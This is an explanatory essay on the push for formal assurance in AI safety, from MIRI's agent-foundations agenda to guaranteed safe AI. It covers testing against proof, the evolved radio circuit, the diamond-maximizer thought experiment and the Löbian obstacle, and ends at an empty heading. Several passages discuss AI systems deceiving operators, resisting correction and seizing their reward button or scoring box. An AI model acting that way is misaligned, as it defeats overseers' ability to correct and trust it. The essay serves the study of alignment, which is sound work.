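# From Highly Reliable Agent Designs to Guaranteed Safe AI: The Demand for Formal Assurance

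## Testing, formal proof and the two research programmes

Formal assurance, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the attempt to justify trust in a system by mathematical argument as well as by observing its behaviour. Engineers have long wanted such assurance for aircraft controllers and medical devices. Researchers in two programmes have called for it for AI systems that may become more capable than the people who build them. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the earlier programme for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It centred on highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the later programme, guaranteed safe AI (GS AI). Between the two, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy examined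 MIRI's research at length and was largely sceptical of it.

Both programmes rely on a distinction that computer scientists drew long before either of them existed.

### Testing and proving

Testing a system means running it on some cases and observing what happens, whereas proving something about it means reasoning from a description of how it works to a conclusion that holds in every case the assumptions allow.

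The difference matters because people can almost never test every case. In *On the reliability of programs*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to test a single machine instruction exhaustively. His university's computer multiplied numbers of 27 binary digits, which makes 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At 2¹⁴ multiplications a second (about 16,000), trying each of them once would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or roughly 30,000 years. Any practical test would therefore cover a negligible share of the cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". He added that testing is the only option for as long as people treat a mechanism as a black box, known only through its inputs and outputs. To do better, they have to study its internal structure and reason that if certain cases work, all the others must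 work too. Today RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, gives the same limit of testing as its reason for working on systems that are safe by design.

Binary search is a program small enough to show both methods at work. It finds a target value in a sorted list by checking the middle value, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating. The program keeps two numbers, low and high, which mark the ends of the range it still has to search. On each pass it computes the midpoint, (low + high) / 2 rounded down, and compares the value there with the target. If that value is too small, the program moves low to just above the midpoint, and if it is too large, the program moves high to just below. If the two values match, the program reports the position, and if low passes high, it reports that the target is absent.

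A tester might try an empty list, a list with one element, and some lists of ten with the value being searched for at the start, at the end or missing. If every answer is right, the tester knows that the program works on those lists and has some reason to expect it to work on others.

A proof rests instead on an invariant, a statement that stays true for the whole run: if the value is in the list, it lies between low and high. This is true at the start, when low and high mark the two ends of the list. Each pass keeps it true. Because the list is sorted, if the middle value is too small, everything before it is too small as well, so discarding that half cannot lose the value. The same reasoning applies to the other half when the middle value is too large. Each pass also shortens the stretch by at least one element, so the run has to end, either at the value or with nothing left to search.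 Because the argument doesn't depend on a particular list, it covers every length and every value.

The computer scientist Jon Bentley proved such a program correct in a well-known textbook, *Programming Pearls* (1986), and then tested it. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported that the program still had a bug, which had gone unnoticed for two decades. Joshua Bloch, a software engineer at Google, had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke somebody's program.

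The fault is in the midpoint calculation. Java stores an ordinary whole number in 32 binary digits, so the largest it can hold is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A sum greater than that wraps round to a negative number. Take a list of 1.5 billion elements, with positions numbered from 0. If the first pass discards the lower half, low becomes 750,000,000 while high is still 1,499,999,999. Their sum should be 2,249,999,999, but the machine gets −2,044,967,297, halves it, tries to read an element at a negative position and stops with an error. The fault can appear only in lists of about a billion elements (2³⁰) or more. Bloch notes that such lists were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

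The tests missed the fault because nobody ran a case in which it shows. The proof covered lists of every length, and its reasoning was sound, but it falsely assumed that the machine's integers have no maximum. Writing the midpoint as low + (high − low) / 2 removes the problem, because no intermediate result in the search then exceeds high. Even so, Bloch declined to declare the program free of bugs, and held that one has to test a program as well as prove it correct. An engineer at Nokia later pointed out that Bloch's first fix for the C version relied on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined.

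### What a proof is about

Stated in full, Bentley's result is roughly that, in a model where integers have no upper limit, this program meets the specification "return the position of the value, or report that it is absent". A model here is a mathematical description of the setting in which the program runs, and a specification is a mathematical statement of what counts as acceptable. Formal verification means proving that a program or system meets a specification under stated assumptions. If the model or the specification changes, the proof may no longer apply, even if the program stays the same.

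A proof can show that a program fits a model, but not that the model fits the world. Smith (1985) made this point in *The Limits of Correctness*, presented to a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, and wrote that there was no theory at all of the fit between model and world. He discussed a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to earth. The people who assessed the warning discounted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. Nobody had proved the system correct, but on Smith's account a proof would not have prevented the error, because the designers had not foreseen lunar reflections and the proof would have relied on the same incomplete model. Similarly, a bicycle contains too little iron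 to trigger traffic lights that detect vehicles by their metal, and no proof about the control program would reveal that.

A written specification can also fail to capture what people want. Smith imagines a public that wants peace. That wish passes through a president, a defence department, weapons designers and several sets of engineers, until a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire. The program may meet the technician's specification perfectly and still fail the public. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column that egdaylight quotes, traced virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements, meaning faults in what people had asked the software to do.

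### Agents, policies and alignment

Unlike a binary search, which answers a question and stops, the systems that concern both research programmes are agents, meaning that they take in observations and produce actions that affect their surroundings. Soares and Fallenstein describe a standard formal model in which this happens in turns. On each turn, the agent reads one input and writes one output, and the output affects how the environment behaves. The agent's policy is the rule by which it turns what it has observed into actions, however the rule is implemented. A thermostat's policy can be as simple as turning the heat on below 19 degrees and off above that. The policy of a modern AI system is typically contained in a neural network with billions of numerical settings produced by training, and nobody can simply read it off as a list of rules.

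The specification for a binary search concerns only inputs and outputs. With an agent, people usually care about outcomes, such as whether a system that sets drug doses harms the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a claim about outcomes needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. They also give a simple formula for how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If a policy provably meets its specification over n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then one should believe that the policy will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the same proof over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand.

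Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. A system can fall short by pursuing good goals erratically or by reliably pursuing harmful ones. HRAD concerns reliability, whatever the goals are.

How much confidence people should demand in a system depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone could repair it afterwards. Bloch's bug stopped a program, someone reported it, and a one-line change fixed it. Societies demand far more confidence where failures kill, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that a comparably dangerous AI should have to meet at least the standards used to certify aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. An AI more capable than its makers would call for a still higher standard, because they might be unable to foresee or understand its plans, or to notice and correct its faults. Soares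 and Fallenstein expect most goals to give such a system incentives to deceive its operators and resist changes to its behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that in a conflict of interests the more intelligent side would tend to prevail, as a grandmaster beats a novice at chess. People who share these expectations will want grounds for confidence before the system runs, because they may not get a second attempt.

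### Who the parties are

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to hasten smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky soon came to see the values of such an AI as a problem. In 2013 the organisation took its present name and turned to mathematical research. The best-known part of this research was HRAD, an attempt to give a complete and principled account of how an agent should reason and decide so that it reliably pursues the goals it is given. MIRI now works mainly on public outreach and calls for a stop to AI development until someone solves the alignment problem.

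Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. It assessed HRAD while it was still called Open Philanthropy.

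The GS AI paper has seventeen authors. David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", was at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder of research, and Joar Skalse was at Oxford. Their co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark, and specialists in formal verification such as Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett. Another co-author, Steve Omohundro, links the paper to the older programme, because Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2008 paper of his for the claim that more resources help with nearly any goal. The GS AI paper proposes a family of methods for giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. These methods use a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which is a procedure for establishing how far the system meets the specification relative to the model.

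The main events run as follows.

- 23 December 2014: MIRI releases its research agenda. The original title, as MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* shows, was *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI announced the "Agent Foundations" title in 2016, to distinguish the agenda from a second one on machine learning.
- August 2016: Open Philanthropy recommends a grant of $500,000 to MIRI, despite "strong reservations" about the research. The date comes from Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.
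- July 2017: Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for risks from advanced AI, publishes an essay with his own assessment of HRAD.
- October 2017: Open Philanthropy renews and enlarges its support, to $3,750,000 over three years, and explains the decision in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.
- 2020: MIRI's leaders grow pessimistic that their existing lines of research will bear fruit in time, and begin to change course.
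- May 2024: Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors publish the GS AI paper.

In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding of why a system could be expected to behave well. Nearly ten years later, in the GS AI paper, Dalrymple and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the system, or its output, meets a specification, and they allowed that the system itself might remain uninterpretable. How much of the earlier demand survived into the later programme, and what exactly would one of its guarantees cover?

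## MIRI's case that trustworthy AI needs formal understanding

Soares and Fallenstein divided the task of building a beneficial AI into three challenges. Programmers have to make an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, specify goals that are actually beneficial, and ensure that the agent cooperates while they correct their inevitable mistakes. Most of the agenda concerns reliability, which offered the most questions that researchers could already work on. For all three challenges, Soares and Fallenstein held that it isn't enough for a system to seem to meet them, and that people also need a formal understanding of what justifies their confidence in it.

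Soares and Fallenstein argue for this standard because a smarter-than-human system that isn't aligned could do catastrophic damage. Such a system would also be very good at searching through possible plans for the ones that best serve its goals, and it could settle on plans its programmers had never imagined. Testers can only try the situations they think of. For everything else, they rely on what the two researchers call a "gut-level intuition" that the system will keep working. That isn't enough when a failure could be catastrophic, however extensive the tests.

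Search also makes untested cases more dangerous than they are in an ordinary program. The bug in Bentley's binary search did no harm until somebody happened to have a list of about a billion elements. But when a system searches for the best available plan, it can reach an untested case without such an accident, because if the testers left out a feature of the world that allows a higher score, the search will tend to find plans that use it.

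### The circuit that became a radio

Soares and Fallenstein's evidence for this comes from electronics. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a steadily repeating signal. Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in many different ways by setting electronic switches. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, generated candidate circuits, tested each one on the physical board and bred the next generation from the highest scorers. The target was a signal of 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to time an oscillator, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, and Layzell wanted to see whether the algorithm could manage without any.

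At first he scored circuits only on the frequency and strength of their oscillation. This failed because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. To get the process started, he rewarded any strong output, even noise. Ten of the twenty runs then produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. It seems that they were picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and that these waves were steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The printed tracks on the board acted as the aerial.

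Other circuits depended on the laboratory in different ways. Some worked only while the researchers' oscilloscope was plugged in, because it gave them a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

A simulation would have hidden all of this. Bird and Layzell point out that experimenters simulate only the aspects of the environment that they think are relevant, and few people would think to include the radio emissions of the computer next door. In *MIRI's Approach*, which MIRI published in 2015, Soares drew the lesson for testing. Suppose that the researchers had wanted a circuit that would work on any board, in any room, and had tested their algorithm extensively on a virtual board with every feature they considered important. They would have noticed nothing wrong. (Soares also wrote that the evolved circuit avoided the board's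 built-in capacitors, as if the algorithm had passed over a standard part. In fact, Layzell had left capacitors out on purpose.)

The experiment is good evidence that even a simple search can exploit parts of the world that nobody modelled, but weaker evidence that only formal understanding would help. The researchers found the radio with an ordinary laboratory instrument, and Layzell had made it possible by deliberately loosening the score. But Soares and Fallenstein were worried about systems whose strategies lie beyond their programmers' experience and imagination, and inspecting such a system afterwards might be too late.

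The successful oscillators are in some ways more telling, because they passed their test and yet Bird and Layzell found it difficult to work out how they functioned. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected failed to oscillate. Nobody could say exactly why the circuits worked or where they would stop working. Bird and Layzell add that tighter constraints on the search would have made the circuits easier to understand, but would have given up the possible advantages of unconventional design.

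### What formal understanding means

Soares and Fallenstein use "formal understanding" to mean that people should know precisely what problem they want the system to solve and precisely why they can expect this practical system to solve it. Nobody can explain an actual smarter-than-human system until somebody has a design for one, but theorists can describe the problem in advance, and MIRI proposed to do that research.

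MIRI uses chess to show the value of such a description. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay arguing that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had to be a hoax. He reasoned that gears can carry out the steps of Charles Babbage's calculating machine because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the position, and even if a player's own move did, the opponent's would not. Poe concluded that only a thinking being could play. The Turk was a hoax, but Poe was wrong that a machine could not play chess.

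The mathematician Claude Shannon showed why in 1950. The legal moves from a position form a tree, which branches with each possible reply until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Working backwards from these endings gives the value of each earlier position. A position is winning if at least one move leads to a position that is losing for the opponent, and losing if every move leads to one that is winning for the opponent. Carried back to the start, this yields perfect play, and each step is as mechanical as those of Babbage's machine.

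Building the full game tree is infeasible, so a practical chess program looks a few moves ahead and then estimates how good the resulting positions are, for example by counting pieces. The theory is still useful because it shows what the count estimates and therefore where it will mislead. If the program stops looking midway through an exchange of queens, the count will be badly wrong. Soares and Fallenstein write that it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic without first understanding trees and backtracking. They wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for computer chess.

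Probability theory gives a more direct example of what formal tools can do for safety. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). If a system starts by giving H a probability of zero, P(H | E) is also zero whatever the evidence, so the system can never learn that H is true. An engineer who knows the rule can find this flaw by looking at the system's starting assumptions, without running any tests. Soares mentions this check as something researchers would lack if they had built neural networks without any formal understanding of probability. He thought they might still have got quite far, but would have had a harder time making reliable systems.

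Engineers in other fields build devices that have to work the first time in places where they can't be tested beforehand. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety* gives the example of a solar probe component that worked very well, although its makers couldn't test it in outer space, let alone in the sun's corona. Confidence in such a device must come from understanding the device and its surroundings, as well as from testing its parts.

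Soares and Fallenstein admit that in many cases people have built things that worked and only later developed the theory to explain them. But they claim that where mistakes can kill people, certain theoretical insights ought to come first, and that AI researchers may not produce them in time unless somebody sets out to. Soares was fairly optimistic that people could do this. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had worked out a theory of computation that proved useful once there were computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov had given probability a rigorous foundation after centuries in which mathematicians kept running into paradoxes. These examples are all successes, though, so they don't show how often such attempts fail.

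### The diamond-making program

To find gaps in theory, Soares asked what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". His main example removes two of the hardest features of the real problem, limited computing power and human values. The programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and to some robotic factories and laboratories, and the goal is to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) explains that the goal is diamond because physics makes it clear what counts as diamond. Soares defines it as carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

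Nobody knew how to write this program, although researchers did know how to solve computer vision in the same idealised sense. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. With enough computing power, a program could solve this task as follows.

1. Treat every possible computer program, up to some limit of complexity, as a hypothesis about how the box works.
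2. Discard the hypotheses that don't fit what the box has done so far.
3. Give more weight to the simpler ones among those that remain.
4. Choose the answers that, according to the weighted hypotheses, will lead to the highest score.

This is a bounded version of AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. The bounded version is far too slow to use, but it shows that the problem is solvable in principle and that the remaining difficulty is efficiency.

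The method works even though the hypotheses are opaque, because the program only runs each one to see what score it predicts. This is also why the box has to be indestructible. If the program could break it open, the plan with the highest predicted score would very likely be to do so and alter the box to give the maximum score forever.

A computer meant to make diamond has no score to predict, so it has to model the world, predict what would happen under each plan, and rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain. To rank them, it has to find the carbon atoms in its own predictions. It can't do this with an opaque hypothesis, which only forecasts what its sensors will register. A supervisor could supply a score by pressing a reward button whenever the computer seemed to be making diamond, but a capable system would do best by seizing control of the button, just as it would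 do best by breaking open the box.

The diamond program therefore needs a world model that it can inspect, even as the model's physics improves. The model might start with atoms as the basic units of matter and later be revised to show that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. The part of the program that measures diamond would then have to find diamond in a model that may no longer list atoms at all. Soares wrote that researchers could not yet build such an inspectable model even by brute force. The agenda calls this difficulty ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing.

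In the comments on MIRI's 2015 post, one reader suggested that part of the problem came from assuming unlimited computing power. With that much power, AIXI can replace all its higher-level descriptions with a single model made of the smallest parts. A system with limited resources would instead keep several models, some coarse and some fine, and switch between them as needed. It would then have to keep its concept of carbon correctly linked to the finer models. The reader expected AI researchers to solve this in the normal course of their work, since any general AI would need a solution. This version of the problem is more realistic, but people who wanted to trust the system would still need a way to know that the link was correct.

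### Choosing the problems

Asking what remains unsolved in simpler settings produced far more problems than MIRI's three-person research team could handle in 2015. Soares and Fallenstein used four criteria to choose among them. They wanted problems that were tractable, meaning concrete enough to make progress on without a design for a smarter-than-human system, and uncrowded, meaning normal AI research was unlikely to solve them. They also wanted problems that were focused, so that solutions would help with aligned systems in particular, and unsafe to delegate to machines.

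The preference for uncrowded problems explains why the agenda does not cover program verification. Soares and Fallenstein call it "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but left it out primarily because a lively community was already working on it. They wanted to develop the theory that would give people something worth verifying. A proof needs a specification, and nobody had yet specified what it means for an agent to reason well about a world it is part of.

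It is debatable whether the chosen problems were specific to alignment. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that some people thought topics such as decision theory sounded like general AI research, and that progress on them might make it easier to design any intelligent system. They reply that developers might well reach smarter-than-human AI using heuristics they poorly understood, but would be unlikely to align it that way. Theory would therefore matter much more to those trying to build a safe system than to those who just wanted a powerful one.

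The warning about delegation has become more relevant as AI systems have taken on more research. Soares and Fallenstein thought that AI might eventually do much of the work of computer science, and that some of it would be fairly safe to delegate. An automated engineer could contribute usefully to computer vision even if its own vision were poor at first. But if the engineer is highly intelligent and has incentives to deceive its programmers, they can't safely delegate any AI problem to it, including removing those incentives. Soares observed that people can hardly count on a machine to design reliable reasoning if its own reasoning is unreliable.

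Even with an honest assistant, people also have to know what to ask for. Someone who understands Bayesian inference could ask an AI for better and better approximations to it, and judge them against it. Before probability theory existed, people could only have asked vaguely for good ways to revise their confidence, and would have found it hard to tell whether the answer was any good.

Soares and Fallenstein thought early smarter-than-human systems might design safer successors if people could trust their research enough, so they looked for the understanding that a first, minimal reliable system would need. People still discuss leaving the rest to AI. *Resources for Chapter 11*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" among the questions the chapter answers.

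### What MIRI did not claim

Soares and Fallenstein wanted formal understanding in addition to extensive testing, which Soares described as "essential, but not sufficient". Soares did not expect anyone to run the idealised algorithms. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion, didn't compute a full game tree, and Google DeepMind wasn't trying to build AIXI. The ideal is valuable for the concepts that people develop while working it out. Soares later added that he did not expect an advanced AI's code to be free of bugs or literally proved safe before it was worth running.

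In the comments on the 2015 post, Jacob Cannell argued that MIRI's researchers were applying the habits of traditional computer science to a field where everything is an approximation. He compared AI to computer graphics, in which engineers combine many special-purpose tricks and test them by experiment because the trade-offs are too complicated for formal analysis. Soares replied that exact solutions were "clearly off the table", but that researchers didn't therefore have to settle for a pile of tricks. In the 1970s, the builders of expert systems, which reasoned from databases of logical sentences using improvised rules, could have made the same argument as Cannell. Then Judea Pearl and others formalised probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another, and made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. Soares believed that other tools of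 this importance were still missing.

Cannell answered that graphical models had replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now displacing them nearly everywhere. Soares had wondered how a programmer from the future would explain the way an AI models the world. He strongly expected the programmer to describe the algorithm, but he allowed that Cannell might expect to hear that it was just a big neural net, trained for a long time. Cannell's side has done better here, since the most capable AI systems today are large neural networks, and their developers can explain how they were trained much better than how they work. This counts against Soares's forecast, but it doesn't show that such systems are safe to trust. MIRI had feared from the start that people would build powerful systems without understanding them.

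### Where the reasoning takes place

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI at the time, made this fear more precise by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning in an AI system. Top-level reasoning uses algorithms that the system's designers know and understand. It produces subsystem reasoning, which the designers by default don't understand. In AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, the top level includes a method for searching possible moves and a procedure for training a neural network on games the program plays against itself. Whatever happens inside the trained network when it suggests a move is subsystem reasoning. In Layzell's experiment, the genetic algorithm would be the top level and the evolved circuit would be the subsystem.

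MIRI argued that the first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of history will probably be good at consequentialist reasoning, which means predicting the consequences of actions and choosing actions accordingly. If AI development continues on its default path, this ability will arise in subsystems rather than at the top level, where designers could follow it. Reasoning that arises this way is likely to come with goals that nobody chose, and an extremely capable system with such goals would cause a catastrophe. HRAD was an attempt to avoid this by working out what good reasoning consists of, so that developers could build it into the top level.

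Several of these steps are open to doubt. AlphaGo reasons about the consequences of moves on a board but not about consequences in the physical world, so perhaps systems that are powerful within limited domains could do the important work. Training might also push a subsystem's goals towards the intended ones. Today's large neural networks do fit the prediction that, by default, much of a system's reasoning would happen in parts that its designers don't understand. Even if MIRI's research had fully succeeded, the top-level reasoning would still have needed the right goal. Taylor also conceded that nobody had made a clear argument that MIRI's topics were the right way to study good reasoning, and thought the choice rested mostly on intuition.

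Soares did not think people had to understand good reasoning to build a highly capable AI. He would have been less worried if they did, presumably because nobody could then reach dangerous capabilities without gaining that understanding along the way. He thought good reasoning has a fairly simple description, and that people who knew it would be better able to design systems whose reasoning they could see.

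### Four arguments under one name

Supporters and critics of HRAD often talked past each other. In 2020, Issa Rice complained in *Plausible cases for HRAD work* that it wasn't clear what they disagreed about. Rice and Manheim (2022) developed that post into a paper, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, which separates four arguments they call incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction.

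They also distinguish between precise and imprecise theories. A precise theory is exact enough for people to build further levels of theory on it. Economists, for instance, have tried to derive markets from individual preferences, and inflation and recessions from markets. Their theory is precise to the extent that they succeeded. An imprecise theory, like a good analogy, can help with the case at hand but won't support a further level.

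Incidental utility is the most modest argument. It holds that people learn something useful for AI safety from the research, such as how a flawed decision procedure might fail, without claiming that the research matters more than other work. The argument requires no exact theory. Critics respond that research that teaches people about reasoning might also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Wei Dai, who had argued for incidental utility, gave this as a reason he stopped working on decision theory.

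The other three arguments are much more ambitious. In each, HRAD is the most important kind of safety research, and nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without it. The first is the deconfusion argument, that people are too confused about basic notions such as agency and counterfactuals (what would happen if an agent did something that it will not in fact do) to have much hope of aligning such an AI. Yudkowsky compared the situation to planning a rocket trip to the Moon without having invented calculus. Deconfusion requires clearer concepts but not necessarily an exact theory. Abram Demski of MIRI doubted that any "true rationality" exists in the world, but he worked on the subject anyway because safety research seemed fairly hopeless while people were so confused.

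Precise specification requires a theory exact enough to let people build an agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. Prediction requires a theory so exact that people could take any agent, including an opaque neural network, and say roughly what it will do. Rice and Manheim express the difference in logical terms. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict, to a satisfying degree, how the advanced AI system x will act. Precise specification needs a theory that makes ∃x P(x) true, so that P holds for at least one system, while prediction needs one that makes ∀x P(x) true, so that P holds for every system, however it was made.

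Demski thought people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for HRAD on the basis of prediction, although some critics seemed to attribute that argument to MIRI. They name one clear supporter of the argument, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, who compared the desired theory to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics, but in practice they can't predict much of interest without the higher-level theory.

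Some critics of the demand for an exact theory doubt that one exists. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, expected MIRI's theories to remain relatively imprecise, and Paul Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy. Others think even an exact theory might be of little use for real AI systems. Neither objection applies to deconfusion, but Shah objected to it because he thought an imprecise theory was too many steps removed from a finished AI to help anyone align it.

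Shah's objection to deconfusion is serious for the 2014 agenda. Clearer concepts may be enough for people to know what problem they want an AI to solve, and several people at MIRI defended its work in those terms. But Soares and Fallenstein also wanted people to know precisely why a practical system will solve that problem. This comes close to precise specification, because people would have to understand how at least one advanced agent works well enough to explain in advance why it will behave well.

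## What a guarantee about the agent itself would have required

To explain in advance why an agent will behave well, people would need to know what good reasoning is for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, has limited time to think, and may build something smarter than itself. Soares and Fallenstein divided this question into four problems, which together make up HRAD.

### The four problems

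An agent has to learn what sort of world it is in. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI took its preference for simple hypotheses from a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. Both AIXI and Solomonoff's method treat the agent as separate from its environment. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world, so it should consider only worlds that contain it. Nobody knew how to define that set of worlds, what simplicity would mean for them, or how to score the agent. Soares and Fallenstein call this topic realistic world models, and it includes the problem of finding diamond in a changing model of physics.

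In decision theory, the best action is naturally defined as the one that would have the best result. Because a deterministic program will take only one action, applying this definition means describing worlds in which the program does something it doesn't do. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and so favours defection, even though the copy must make the same move as the agent. One could instead treat the two moves as changing together, but it is less clear what to do about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that matches the agent only 98 per cent of the time.

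Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can represent the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box, but not of someone who knows which machine it is and hasn't had time to work out where the ball will go. The theory assumes that people know every consequence of what they believe. Almost all of an AI's reasoning about the effects of a plan or a program would involve logical uncertainty.

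The last problem is Vingean reflection, or reasoning about smarter successors. It is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict smarter-than-human agents. Soares and Fallenstein thought it likely that people would build a generally intelligent system that then creates a superintelligent one, or turns itself into one. The result would depend on how well the original system reasoned about its successors. It can't check what a successor would do in every situation, because a system that could do that would already be as smart as the successor. It has to reason more abstractly, as Deep Blue's programmers did when they knew that their program would play to win but couldn't predict its moves.

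MIRI mostly studied Vingean reflection using formal proof. People already use formal logic when they need extremely reliable software, such as autopilots, and Soares and Fallenstein thought an AI might need something similar before it made a dangerous change to itself.

### An agent that acts only on proof

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent of this kind. The agent has a fallback action *f*, such as doing nothing. A component called the suggester, which may be very clever but which nobody fully trusts, proposes a different action *a* and supplies a proof that EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*f*), where EU is expected utility. The proof has to be in a fixed formal system T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent checks the proof and takes *a* if the proof is valid and *f* otherwise.

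Anyone who believes the theorems of T are true can see that this agent will do at least as well as its fallback, because it either takes the fallback or takes an action for which T proves EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*f*). The argument doesn't depend on how the suggester works.

Now suppose that the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a new version that has a better suggester but the same design and the same T. Assume also that the new version's fallback is no worse than the old one. The agent needs a proof in T that the replacement is a good idea. Since it can't list everything the new version will do, it would have to repeat the argument that convinced its designers:

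1. According to its code, the new version will take either its fallback action or an action for which it has a proof in T that EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*f*).
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So the new version will do at least as well as its fallback.

T can prove step 1 from the code. For step 2, the designers relied on their belief in T, but the agent can rely only on proofs in T. It therefore needs T to prove "if T proves X, then X" for every statement X of the form EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*f*).

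### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about any formal system T of the usual kind that includes basic arithmetic. If T proves the statement "if T proves X, then X", then T also proves X.

One way to see why uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves X, then X".
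2. Make a new system, S, by adding the axiom "X is false" to T. S then proves that T does not prove X.
3. Adding "X is false" to T produces a contradiction exactly when T already proves X. So in proving that T does not prove X, S has proved that S is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, S must therefore be inconsistent.
5. By the equivalence in step 3, T proves X.

So if T proved "if T proves X, then X" for every X, it would prove every X, including 0 = 1. Even if T proved this conditional only for the statements the agent needs, it would prove that EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*f*) for every action *a*. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, this would make the fallback the worst of all possible policies. The agent would also approve any action, provided the suggester attached the proof, so the guarantee would be worthless.

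If there is good reason to think T is consistent, as with ZFC, the agent has the opposite problem. Step 2 of its argument is missing, so it can't approve even an obviously harmless rewrite. This is the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described it in work presented in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent is one that will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself. Fallenstein and Soares found that the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it proves that the rewrite is an improvement.

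Fallenstein and Soares use an example, the procrastination paradox, to argue that the problem is more than a quirk of formal logic. An agent wants somebody to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. On each turn it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice on the next turn. It reasons that next time it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent may as well wait. The same reasoning applies on every later turn, so the agent never presses the button.

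The agent goes wrong because it trusts its future reasoning too much. An agent that uses plain ZFC can't make this argument, so it presses the button. A good solution to the Löbian obstacle would have to let an agent trust its successors enough to approve safe rewrites, but not so much that it puts off its task forever.

### Ways round the obstacle

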